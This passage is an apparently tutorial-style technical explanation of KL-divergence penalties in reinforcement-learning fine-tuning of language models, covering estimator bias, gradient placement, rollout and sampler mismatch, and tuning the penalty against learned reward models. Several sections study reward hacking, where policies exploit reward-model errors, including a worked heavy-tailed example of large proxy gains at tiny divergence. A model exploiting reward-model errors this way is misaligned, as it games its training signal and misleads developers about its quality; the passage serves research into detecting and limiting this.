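All three formulas use only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. It samples text as before, but sums the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position. In the two-token example, it returns 0.193 every time. Over longer responses, some noise remains because the divergence at each position depends on the text sampled before it. Statisticians call this technique *Rao–Blackwellization*.

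In the film-review test, the new estimator cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. Amini and colleagues also used it to compute the penalty's gradient during reinforcement learning, and over five runs the reward and the KL varied much less than with the k1-style gradient. They then trained 18 models with each method, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. These were GPT-2 models with a sentiment classifier as the reward, so the size of the benefit in a large chat model is uncertain.

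The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the models, but storing whole distributions takes more memory, with 100,000 numbers per position instead of one. To save memory, *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a top-k estimator, built on the k tokens that are most probable under the sampling policy. Such an estimator has to account for the remaining tokens, because leaving them out can give a large error. In the two-token example, summing over the top token alone gives 0.8 × 0.470 = 0.376, about twice the true divergence. The paper reports that combining its estimator with a reference that is a moving average of the policy significantly improves algorithms such as GRPO.

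### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training changes the weights by following a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change improves the objective fastest. Developers can put the KL penalty in the reward, by subtracting β times the estimate from each rollout's score and treating the result as a fixed number. Alternatively, they can put it in the loss, so that the code differentiates the estimate itself with respect to the weights. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), early preference tuning with reward models put the penalty in the reward, and GRPO popularised putting it in the loss.

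The two placements give different gradients. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio and through how often the policy produces each text. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the gradient of an unbiased estimate k as two terms:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)].

An unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. The true gradient has two terms, one for how the weights change the estimate on a fixed batch of rollouts and one for how they change which rollouts are sampled. Differentiating the estimate on a batch that has already been drawn gives only the first term, and putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second.

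In the two-token example, suppose training can only change the difference between the two tokens' logits. Raising that difference makes the policy more lopsided and increases the true KL at a rate of 0.222 nats per unit. Each combination of estimator and placement gives its own value for this rate.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.050 | 0.222 |
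| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the effects of the two tokens cancel, so the penalty adds noise and doesn't move the model toward the reference model at any β. In Tang and Munos's simulation with 100 possible outputs, following this gradient made the divergence grow over time.

The minus sign for k3 in the reward means that the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. k3 is 0.584 for token 2 and only 0.095 for token 1, so the policy learns to avoid token 2, which it already produces less often than the reference does. Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward made every run collapse partly or completely. Several runs with k1 in the loss were also unstable.

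With k3 in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, training stayed stable. This setup's rate of 0.300 equals the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For a single choice, it therefore trains the policy towards the forward-KL optimum, which at β = 1 gave the exploit C a share of 62% instead of 12%. When Tang and Munos simulated reward maximisation with this gradient, the policy converged to that optimum.

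The choice between putting k3 in the loss and using the correct token-level gradient matters more when the policy is far from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the two methods gave similar curves of reward against KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are close. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. In that case the correct gradient reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

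Shah and colleagues found a larger difference in ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05 scored 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%, respectively. However, they compared the methods at equal β, where the two penalties differ in strength. Accuracy in their runs fell as β rose, so part of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty.

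A sum of token-level losses also ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. Suppose both models open with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. After "Yes" they agree, but after "No" the policy's next-token probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 against the reference's 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence after "No" is 0.193 nats, and "No" occurs half the time, so the whole-response divergence is about 0.096 nats. The policy could reduce it by saying "Yes" more often, but a token-by-token loss does not push it to do so, because the two models match at the first token. A correct method includes the log-ratios of all later tokens in each token's penalty. In the imitation experiment, the gradients that included these later effects reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss.

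Developers can correct the token-level gradient in two ways while keeping the penalty in the loss. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), a recipe for models that answer from retrieved documents, replaces k3 with k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model, keeps k3 and multiplies it by the *importance ratio*, the current policy's probability for the token divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. On fresh rollouts the ratio equals 1, so the logged value does not change, but the ratio's derivative is not zero and supplies the missing term. In the example, that term is −0.078, which changes the gradient from 0.300 to 0.222. The gradient still omits each token's effect on later divergence.

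### The adaptive controller

The correct gradient still needs a coefficient. Lambert gives the update rule of the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach their KL targets:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the error e is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. With a measured divergence of 13, e is 0.3, which exceeds the limit, so β rises by the maximum of 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

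Most recipes now use a small fixed β, and some reasoning recipes have no penalty. Lambert notes that a rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller, and that open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, sets β to 0.05 and applies it in the loss. Several changes in training probably contributed to this shift. When a program scores answers 0 or 1, the reward scale is known, so developers have less need for a controller to find a workable β. Responses have also become much longer. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for 24-token continuations would allow only 0.0025 nats per token on a 4,000-token solution, and even less if solutions lengthen during training.

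With a controller, measurement errors also change the penalty. If a bug makes the measured KL negative, e stays at −0.2 and β falls by 2% per update, to about an eighth of its original value after 100 updates. The policy then drifts more freely, but the drift doesn't appear in the log.

### How rollout settings produce a "negative KL"

All these estimators assume the tokens came from the same distribution as the policy's probabilities. Decoding settings can break that assumption. A minimum-length rule, for example, blocks the end-of-text token until a response reaches a set length. Suppose token 1 in the two-token example ends the response and token 2 continues it. The policy would stop 80% of the time, but the rule forces token 2 every time. If the code takes its log-probabilities from the unmodified policy, every forced token gives k1 = −0.916.

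When k1 is in the reward, the penalty becomes a bonus that adds 0.09 to the score for each forced token at β = 0.1. Training then favours text that leads to positions where the policy would have stopped too early. The bonus cancels only if all the responses being compared receive the same amount.

Temperature and truncation cause similar errors. The next table shows the averages the code would log for the same policy and reference under different rollout settings. The last column shows how far the distribution that produced the tokens diverges from the reference.

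| Rollout setting | Share of token 1 | Logged k1 | Logged k3 | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Token 2 forced | 0 | −0.916 | 0.584 | 0.693 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.388 | 0.124 | 0.469 |
| T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.008 | 0.258 | 0.057 |
| Top-k with k = 1, or top-p with p = 0.8 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.095 | 0.693 |

If q is the distribution that produced the tokens, a little algebra gives

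average k1 = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π).

So the logged value is negative whenever the sampled text is closer to the reference than to the policy. In the example, raising the temperature to 3 would give a logged k1 of −0.066.

In every modified row, k1 and k3 err in opposite directions. At T = 0.5, k1 is twice the unmodified policy's true divergence and k3 is about two thirds of it. k3 is positive throughout, so someone who logs only k3 would see no obvious sign of a problem. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 computed on tokens from another source remains nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

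The safest remedy is to generate rollouts at temperature 1 without truncation or length rules. Shah and colleagues did this, except that they set a maximum length. If a recipe needs another temperature, the code should divide the policy's logits by that temperature before computing log-probabilities. For top-k or top-p sampling, the sampler can save the set of tokens that survived the cutoff, and the trainer can rescale the policy's probabilities to sum to 1 over that set. Rescaling the reference model's probabilities over the same set changes what the estimate measures. For example, when only one token survives, both models give it a probability of 1, so the estimate is zero however much the models differ.

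### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even with unmodified sampling, the tokens may come from a slightly different distribution from the one the trainer computes. Large training systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same weights, because they round numbers differently or run their calculations in a different order. The gap widens when the sampler stores weights at lower precision (*quantization*) or is *stale*, still using old weights after the trainer has updated them.

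NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* measures the divergence by exponentiating the absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for each token, then averaging the results. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the company typically finds values below about 1.03 to 1.05 acceptable. In its own tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on mathematics was 61.6% with 16-bit numbers throughout, 58.6% with 8-bit numbers in the sampler only, and 61.3% with 8-bit numbers in both programs. Using 8-bit numbers in both programs, rather than only in the sampler, reduced the divergence and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

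A mismatch of this size hardly affects the KL curve. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.03 at every token, KL(q ‖ π) is roughly 0.0005 nats per token, so k1 is too low by about half a nat over 1,000 tokens. The effect on the weights can be much larger, because it accumulates from one update to the next.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains how a small mismatch between the trainer and the sampler can compound. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the trainer and sampler agree, the updates average to zero. Now let the trainer's probabilities for two tokens be (0.8, 0.2) and the sampler's (0.78, 0.22). The sampler picks token 2 slightly more often than the trainer would, and each update makes the sampled token more probable, so the updates pull the trainer towards the sampler. The sampler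 then receives the new weights and applies its bias again, so its probabilities move by about as much as the trainer's did, and the error compounds. Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update "drift", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

Measuring rewards relative to the average for a prompt, as GRPO does, weakens the pull towards the sampler but doesn't remove it. Partway through a response that is likely to succeed, the expected reward is still above average, so the model is still pulled towards the sampler. After a mistake, the expected reward is below average, so the model is pushed away from the sampler instead.

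The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. This removes the bias, but the ratio can be huge for rare tokens, so practical methods cap it or discard extreme cases, which brings back some bias. Marek and Ryabinin propose *score centering* instead. A token's *score* is the gradient of its log-probability. At each position, they subtract the average score under the sampler's distribution, so the updates again average zero when the reward is constant. In the example, the scores for the logit difference are 0.2 and −0.8, and their average under the sampler is 0.78 × 0.2 − 0.22 × 0.8 = −0.02. Subtracting it gives 0.22 and −0.78, which average zero. The method needs only the sampler's 128 most probable tokens at each position and fills in the rest from the trainer's distribution.

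Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with increasingly severe quantization of the sampler. With mild quantization, uncorrected training ran stably for 800 steps and did as well as training with any correction. As quantization became more severe, score centering began to outperform importance sampling. Marek and Ryabinin report struggling to find natural setups with enough mismatch to distinguish the best methods within a few hours of computing, so many ordinary runs may need no correction.

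A stale sampler is harder to correct. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. They divided each model's KL from a run with matched programs by the KL between two such runs, so a value near 1 means only ordinary variation between runs. Matched training reached 46.5% accuracy.

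| Correction | Quantized: relative KL | Quantized: accuracy | Stale: relative KL | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the errors grow. Rounding differences stay about the same size throughout training, so subtracting their average effect is enough. Staleness grows with every update, and any bias left after the correction widens the next gap. Their method combines score centering with a limit on the staleness ratio, and it refreshes the sampler when the ratios become so uneven that the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples. On the small model with stale weights, it reached a relative KL of 1.93 but an accuracy of only 31.7%, so a low divergence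 from matched training did not restore accuracy. The stale condition was severe, since the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps unless the method refreshed it.

A KL penalty can also steady training with stale rollouts. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on similar puzzles with a deliberately outdated sampler and β = 0.005. Runs without a penalty were unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable. Other recipes limit divergence from the sampler directly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops a response from the loss if it scored below average and the current policy has moved too far from the probabilities the sampler recorded. Lambert regards divergence from the sampler as the main source of instability for models that use tools over many turns. In one recipe he describes for such models, training was stable below five turns and increasingly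 unstable beyond ten.

### Checks when the KL curve looks wrong

The quickest way to check the KL estimate is to look at its value before the first update. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. A clearly positive or negative starting value suggests a difference in the prompt format, the temperature or the model files. In a healthy run, the estimate then rises and may fluctuate. Lambert shows such a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which the reward also rose. He also warns that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Values from two runs are directly comparable only if both are summed over the response or both are averaged per token.

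A slightly negative k1 may be chance. In the two-token example, an average over 16 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.14 nats, so it will sometimes fall below zero. Over 1,000 tokens the standard error is under 0.02, and a negative average would almost certainly mean an error. Logging both k1 and k3 helps to find the error. Their difference is the average of r − 1, which should be close to zero if the tokens really came from the policy. If it isn't, the next step is to regenerate the same prompts at temperature 1 with no truncation, minimum length or repetition penalty. If the gap disappears, the rollout settings caused it. If it remains and the divergence is large, the cause may be the heavy-tail problem that Amini and colleagues found, and computing the sum over the whole vocabulary will show whether it is.

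The next step is to compare the sampler's log-probabilities with the trainer's on identical tokens. Li and colleagues advise passing token IDs between the two programs, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently. The sampler should also report each token's probability under the distribution it was drawn from, including any truncation. Running the trainer once more with the sampler's weights separates rounding from staleness. Any difference that remains is numerical, and the rest of the original gap comes from the trainer's later updates.

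If the KL curve keeps rising whatever the value of β, the penalty may have the wrong gradient. This can be tested by setting all task rewards to zero and training briefly on the penalty alone, starting from a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference. The KL should fall. If it stays flat or rises unevenly, the code may be differentiating k1. If it climbs steadily, k3 may be in the reward.

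A flat KL curve also needs checking if the rollouts are old. In experiments by Li and colleagues, some models collapsed without any sign of it in the KL measured on the stale sampler's text, because the current policy had begun to write text that the old rollouts did not contain. One can catch this by loading the current weights into the sampler at regular intervals, generating new responses to a fixed set of prompts, and computing the KL on those.

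## Setting the penalty against a learned reward model

With a reliable KL estimate, developers can choose β by experiment. They usually train several models at different values of β, save checkpoints during training, and score samples from each checkpoint both with the proxy reward and with human raters or a gold reward model. They then plot both scores against KL from the reference. The proxy reward normally keeps rising, while the true reward rises to a peak and then falls. Developers keep the checkpoint at or just before the true reward's peak, whichever β produced it.

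The horizontal axis shows KL because β alone does not determine how far a run moves from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values.

### Early results with human raters

Ziegler and colleagues plotted proxy reward against KL for a small model trained to write positive text. They also estimated the best possible reward at each divergence without any training, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward/β), which approximates the optimal policy. After two million rollouts the trained policy was well short of this limit, but longer training closed most of the gap. A poor trade-off between reward and KL can therefore mean that a run needs more training rather than a different β. The reweighting method works only at small divergences, because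 at large ones almost none of the reference model's samples resemble the optimal policy's text.

Their human evaluations showed that results depended heavily on the proxy. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on a classifier of product reviews in 77% of cases.

The location of the peak also depends on the measure of true reward. In the summarization tasks, a model that had supervised training before reinforcement learning scored best on ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Labelers preferred the model without supervised training, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news. They rated a baseline that copied the first three sentences higher still. A developer who tuned β to these labelers' ratings would have selected for copying.

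In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported overoptimization in summarization. Summaries optimized too far against the reward model became odd, and people rated them worse.

### Measuring the peak with a gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The policies were GPT-3 models with supervised fine-tuning, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. Because the gold model could score any text, Gao and colleagues could track the "true" reward throughout a run.

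They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and a simple curve fitted it. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

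Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The next table gives the share of the peak gain that remains if a developer stops at other divergences. These shares are the same for every a and b.

| KL relative to the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
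| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

A reinforcement learning run that stops at half the ideal KL loses only 5% of the gain, so there is little reason to push it to its peak. The low end of the table is less certain than the rest because Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds at very small divergences.

The flat top also makes the exact peak hard to find. A win rate near 50% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If 60 checkpoints were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear nearly 4 points better than the rest by chance. A developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts before reporting its score.

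The peak came at a higher KL with larger proxy reward models. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes, and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b can move it a long way. If a/b rose from 3 to 3.3, for example, the peak would move from about 55 nats to about 99. A KL limit tuned for one reward model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

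The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger policy started with a higher score and gained less.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same data did not improve it.

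### Best-of-n as a cheap first test

Best-of-n needs no training, and its divergence has a simple formula. Rank the reference's possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

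| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. If the model often repeats itself, the true divergence is lower than the formula gives, so the formula is in general an upper bound. A model with only one answer gives that answer however many times it is sampled, so its divergence is zero. In the A/B/C example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Long responses are seldom identical, so the formula is nearly exact for them.

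A developer can estimate the whole best-of-n curve from one large sample. Suppose the developer draws N responses to a prompt and ranks them from worst to best by proxy reward. In a random subset of n, the response ranked i has the highest proxy reward with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n score for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind. They chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

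If the gold score peaks at a small n, the reward model needs work before anyone runs reinforcement learning against it. But the KL at which best-of-n peaks is not a usable target for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference for the same improvement. Best-of-n only chooses among the reference's own samples, so its KL grows with log n. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

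The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher.

### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, a stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy but did not change the gold score at a given divergence. They compared the effect to early stopping.

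The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Someone comparing runs by proxy reward and KL alone would wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved the trade-off.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. They also note that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. So even their runs without a KL penalty had some limit on drift.

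Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a test of the early-stopping account. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. If the penalty worked only by stopping runs early, the runs without a penalty should have done as well as those with one. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each model's responses to the reference responses.

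| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of β and the runs without a penalty had no equivalent setting to tune. The win rate with a KL penalty also varied from 25.1% to 38.5% when they repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including supervised fine-tuning and reward model training. Still, the penalty did better at all three model sizes, so it probably does more than early stopping at least sometimes.

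A KL penalty can also fail to prevent over-optimization late in training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their spread, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Of the β values 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, they selected 0.01 by gold win rate. With that setting, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time at the start of training, 55.8% at the best point and 21.0% after 2,000 steps. The gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats, on summaries of at most 53 tokens, and then fell while the proxy reward continued to rise.

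On the AlpacaFarm instructions, the same method lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 37.8% before training to 26.9% at the final checkpoint.

The spacing of the sweep may explain part of the poor Pythia result. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same base model on the same task with the same gold reward model, and reached 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. They searched β from 0.03 to 0.08, which lies between two adjacent values in the other sweep, 0.01 and 0.1. The comparison isn't clean, because they also trained the reward model on more than twice as many preference pairs (about 278,000 compared with 116,000) and sampled rollouts at temperature 0.7 instead of 1. Changing β by a factor of ten at each step is still risky, because even halving it squares the factor by which the optimal policy favours a response. Steps of a factor of two or three are much less likely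 to miss the useful range.

### Resetting the reference

If distance from the original model is the right thing to limit, two training methods that allow the same distance should give about the same true reward. *Reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy, offer a way to test this.

In theory, training in rounds, with each round penalized against the previous round's policy, is the same as lowering β. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(R/β), so after k rounds the original reference's probabilities have been multiplied by exp(kR/β). A single run with a penalty of β/k has the same optimum. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

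Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on Reddit summaries, with a reset every 200 steps and the gold reward model as judge.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, tuned β | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets at any divergence. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by the current round number, which gives the same theoretical optimum as resets at every stage. This schedule did noticeably better than a constant β but worse than resets. Resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed reference at β = 0.06 gave similar proxy rewards around step 1,200, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

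The true reward depends on the path that training takes, as well as on the proxy reward and the theoretical optimum, because many policies can earn the same proxy reward. Some do so by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the *sharpness* of the solution, meaning how quickly the proxy reward drops when the weights change slightly. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp because a small change in wording can remove the unearned reward. In each round, the gradient jumped in size after the reset, then shrank once the reward levelled off. Sharpness fell as the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current text. These results are correlations in training curves, and the proof applies to continuous actions, not to text.

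They then tested the explanation more directly by removing the KL penalty and penalising the squared size of the gradient instead. This method, *gradient regularization*, computes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights and uses the difference between the two gradients to steer towards flatter regions. It gave the highest win rate at all three sizes in the AlpacaFarm table. Steering towards flatness would not help if the reward model is wrong across a broad, flat region, as when it consistently overrates long answers.

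The evidence for resets is more mixed than the summarization results suggest. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, where every run stopped early, resets beat the ordinary penalty at only one of three sizes, by half a percentage point. They also need many more training steps. The logged KL restarts at each reset, so a developer who uses resets should also log the KL against the original model.

### Limiting unreliable updates instead of distance

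SignCert-PO, proposed by Ono and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but gives less weight to training examples where a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of a response's *advantage*. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average for its group, as in GRPO, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. An error in the reward model does the most damage when it changes that sign.

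A reward model's last layer turns a list of numbers describing the response, its features, into a score. SignCert-PO calculates how much the last layer's weights would have to change to flip the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's features from the group average).

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. This treats a high score as suspect when the response is unusual. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group's average features and the other is at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes it less probable.

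The method sets ε from each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below the threshold and has its update reversed. This strong intervention could suppress answers that are unusual because they are good.

On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO ended with a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO at the same β of 0.01. This was also higher than the 55.8% that ideal early stopping would have achieved, and SignCert-PO reached its gold reward at a much smaller KL. Under SignCert-PO, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on about 60% of pairs of the policy's current responses, while under Dr.GRPO agreement fell towards the chance level of 50%.

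The benefit shrank as the models grew. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two win rates were 91.2% and 89.9%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SignCert-PO did slightly worse, at 66.0% against 66.9%. SignCert-PO also did not replace the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001.

Retraining the reward model is an older remedy for the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs on fresh human labels 19 times during a run. About two thirds of the time, labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model whose labels all came from the original policy's text. In the Pythia 1B experiment, retraining the reward model on the policy's current text raised Dr.GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, though Ono and colleagues used only one random seed for the retraining experiments.

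Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the formula predicts a gold score b·d·log k higher than with a single reward model. At the distance where the score would have peaked with a single reward model, two stages would increase the gain in gold score by 69%. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

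The choice of gold model affects all these percentages. When Ono and colleagues had other models judge the final SignCert-PO checkpoints, the win rate was 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Google's Gemma 3. SignCert-PO still beat Dr.GRPO with both judges. A sweep can therefore rank settings fairly reliably even when its absolute scores shouldn't be taken at face value.

### When a small KL permits a large exploit

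Using the plot of reward against KL to set the penalty assumes that a small divergence limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Whether this is true depends on how common very large errors are.

Gao and colleagues consider a case in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A fixed share of any gain in proxy reward is then real, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of each gain is real. Under these assumptions, more optimization never lowers the true reward, so the drops they observed must have another cause. They think the main one is that the policy's text falls outside the range the reward model was trained on.

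Kwa and colleagues raised the opposite case in 2024. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward at a tiny KL without improving the true reward.

Let the probability that the error exceeds t be 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.87. Now take a policy that copies the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a response with an error above 10,000. The reference gives such responses once in 10¹² attempts, and their average error is 15,000. The policy's average proxy reward therefore rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, while its divergence from the reference is only

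0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999 ≈ 0.020 nats.

The exploit requires less KL divergence as it gets more extreme. If the policy picks responses with errors above a million once in 10,000 attempts, the proxy reward rises by about 150 and the KL falls to 0.003 nats. The true reward hardly changes in either case, provided the chosen responses are of ordinary quality, because the policy gives them so rarely.

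With normally distributed errors, a divergence of K nats can raise the average error by at most √(2K) standard deviations. At 0.020 nats, that is 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 17 in the heavy-tailed case.

When the reward R is heavy-tailed over the reference model's text, the penalised objective has no maximum, however large β is. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the average of exp(R/β) over that text, and the heavy tail makes this average infinite.

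This seems unlikely in ordinary training. A reward model is a finite network scoring text of limited length, so its errors have an upper limit. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce an exploit until the model samples it, and a run with two million rollouts will almost certainly never sample a response that comes up once in 10¹². The risk is greater when the model can reach the exploit through small steps that each earn more reward than the last.

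Best-of-n sampling directly tests for heavy tails. As n increases from 1,000 to 60,000, the highest score in a sample should rise by about a third if scores are normally distributed, but almost fourfold with the 1/t³ tail. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, a rise of about 30% over that range. Their reward models therefore behaved as if they had light tails, at least for text that the reference model can produce in 60,000 attempts.

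A simple precaution is to cap the reward, for instance at the highest score seen in a large sample from the reference model. This limits what any single response can gain, but it also ignores real differences in quality above the cap.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence

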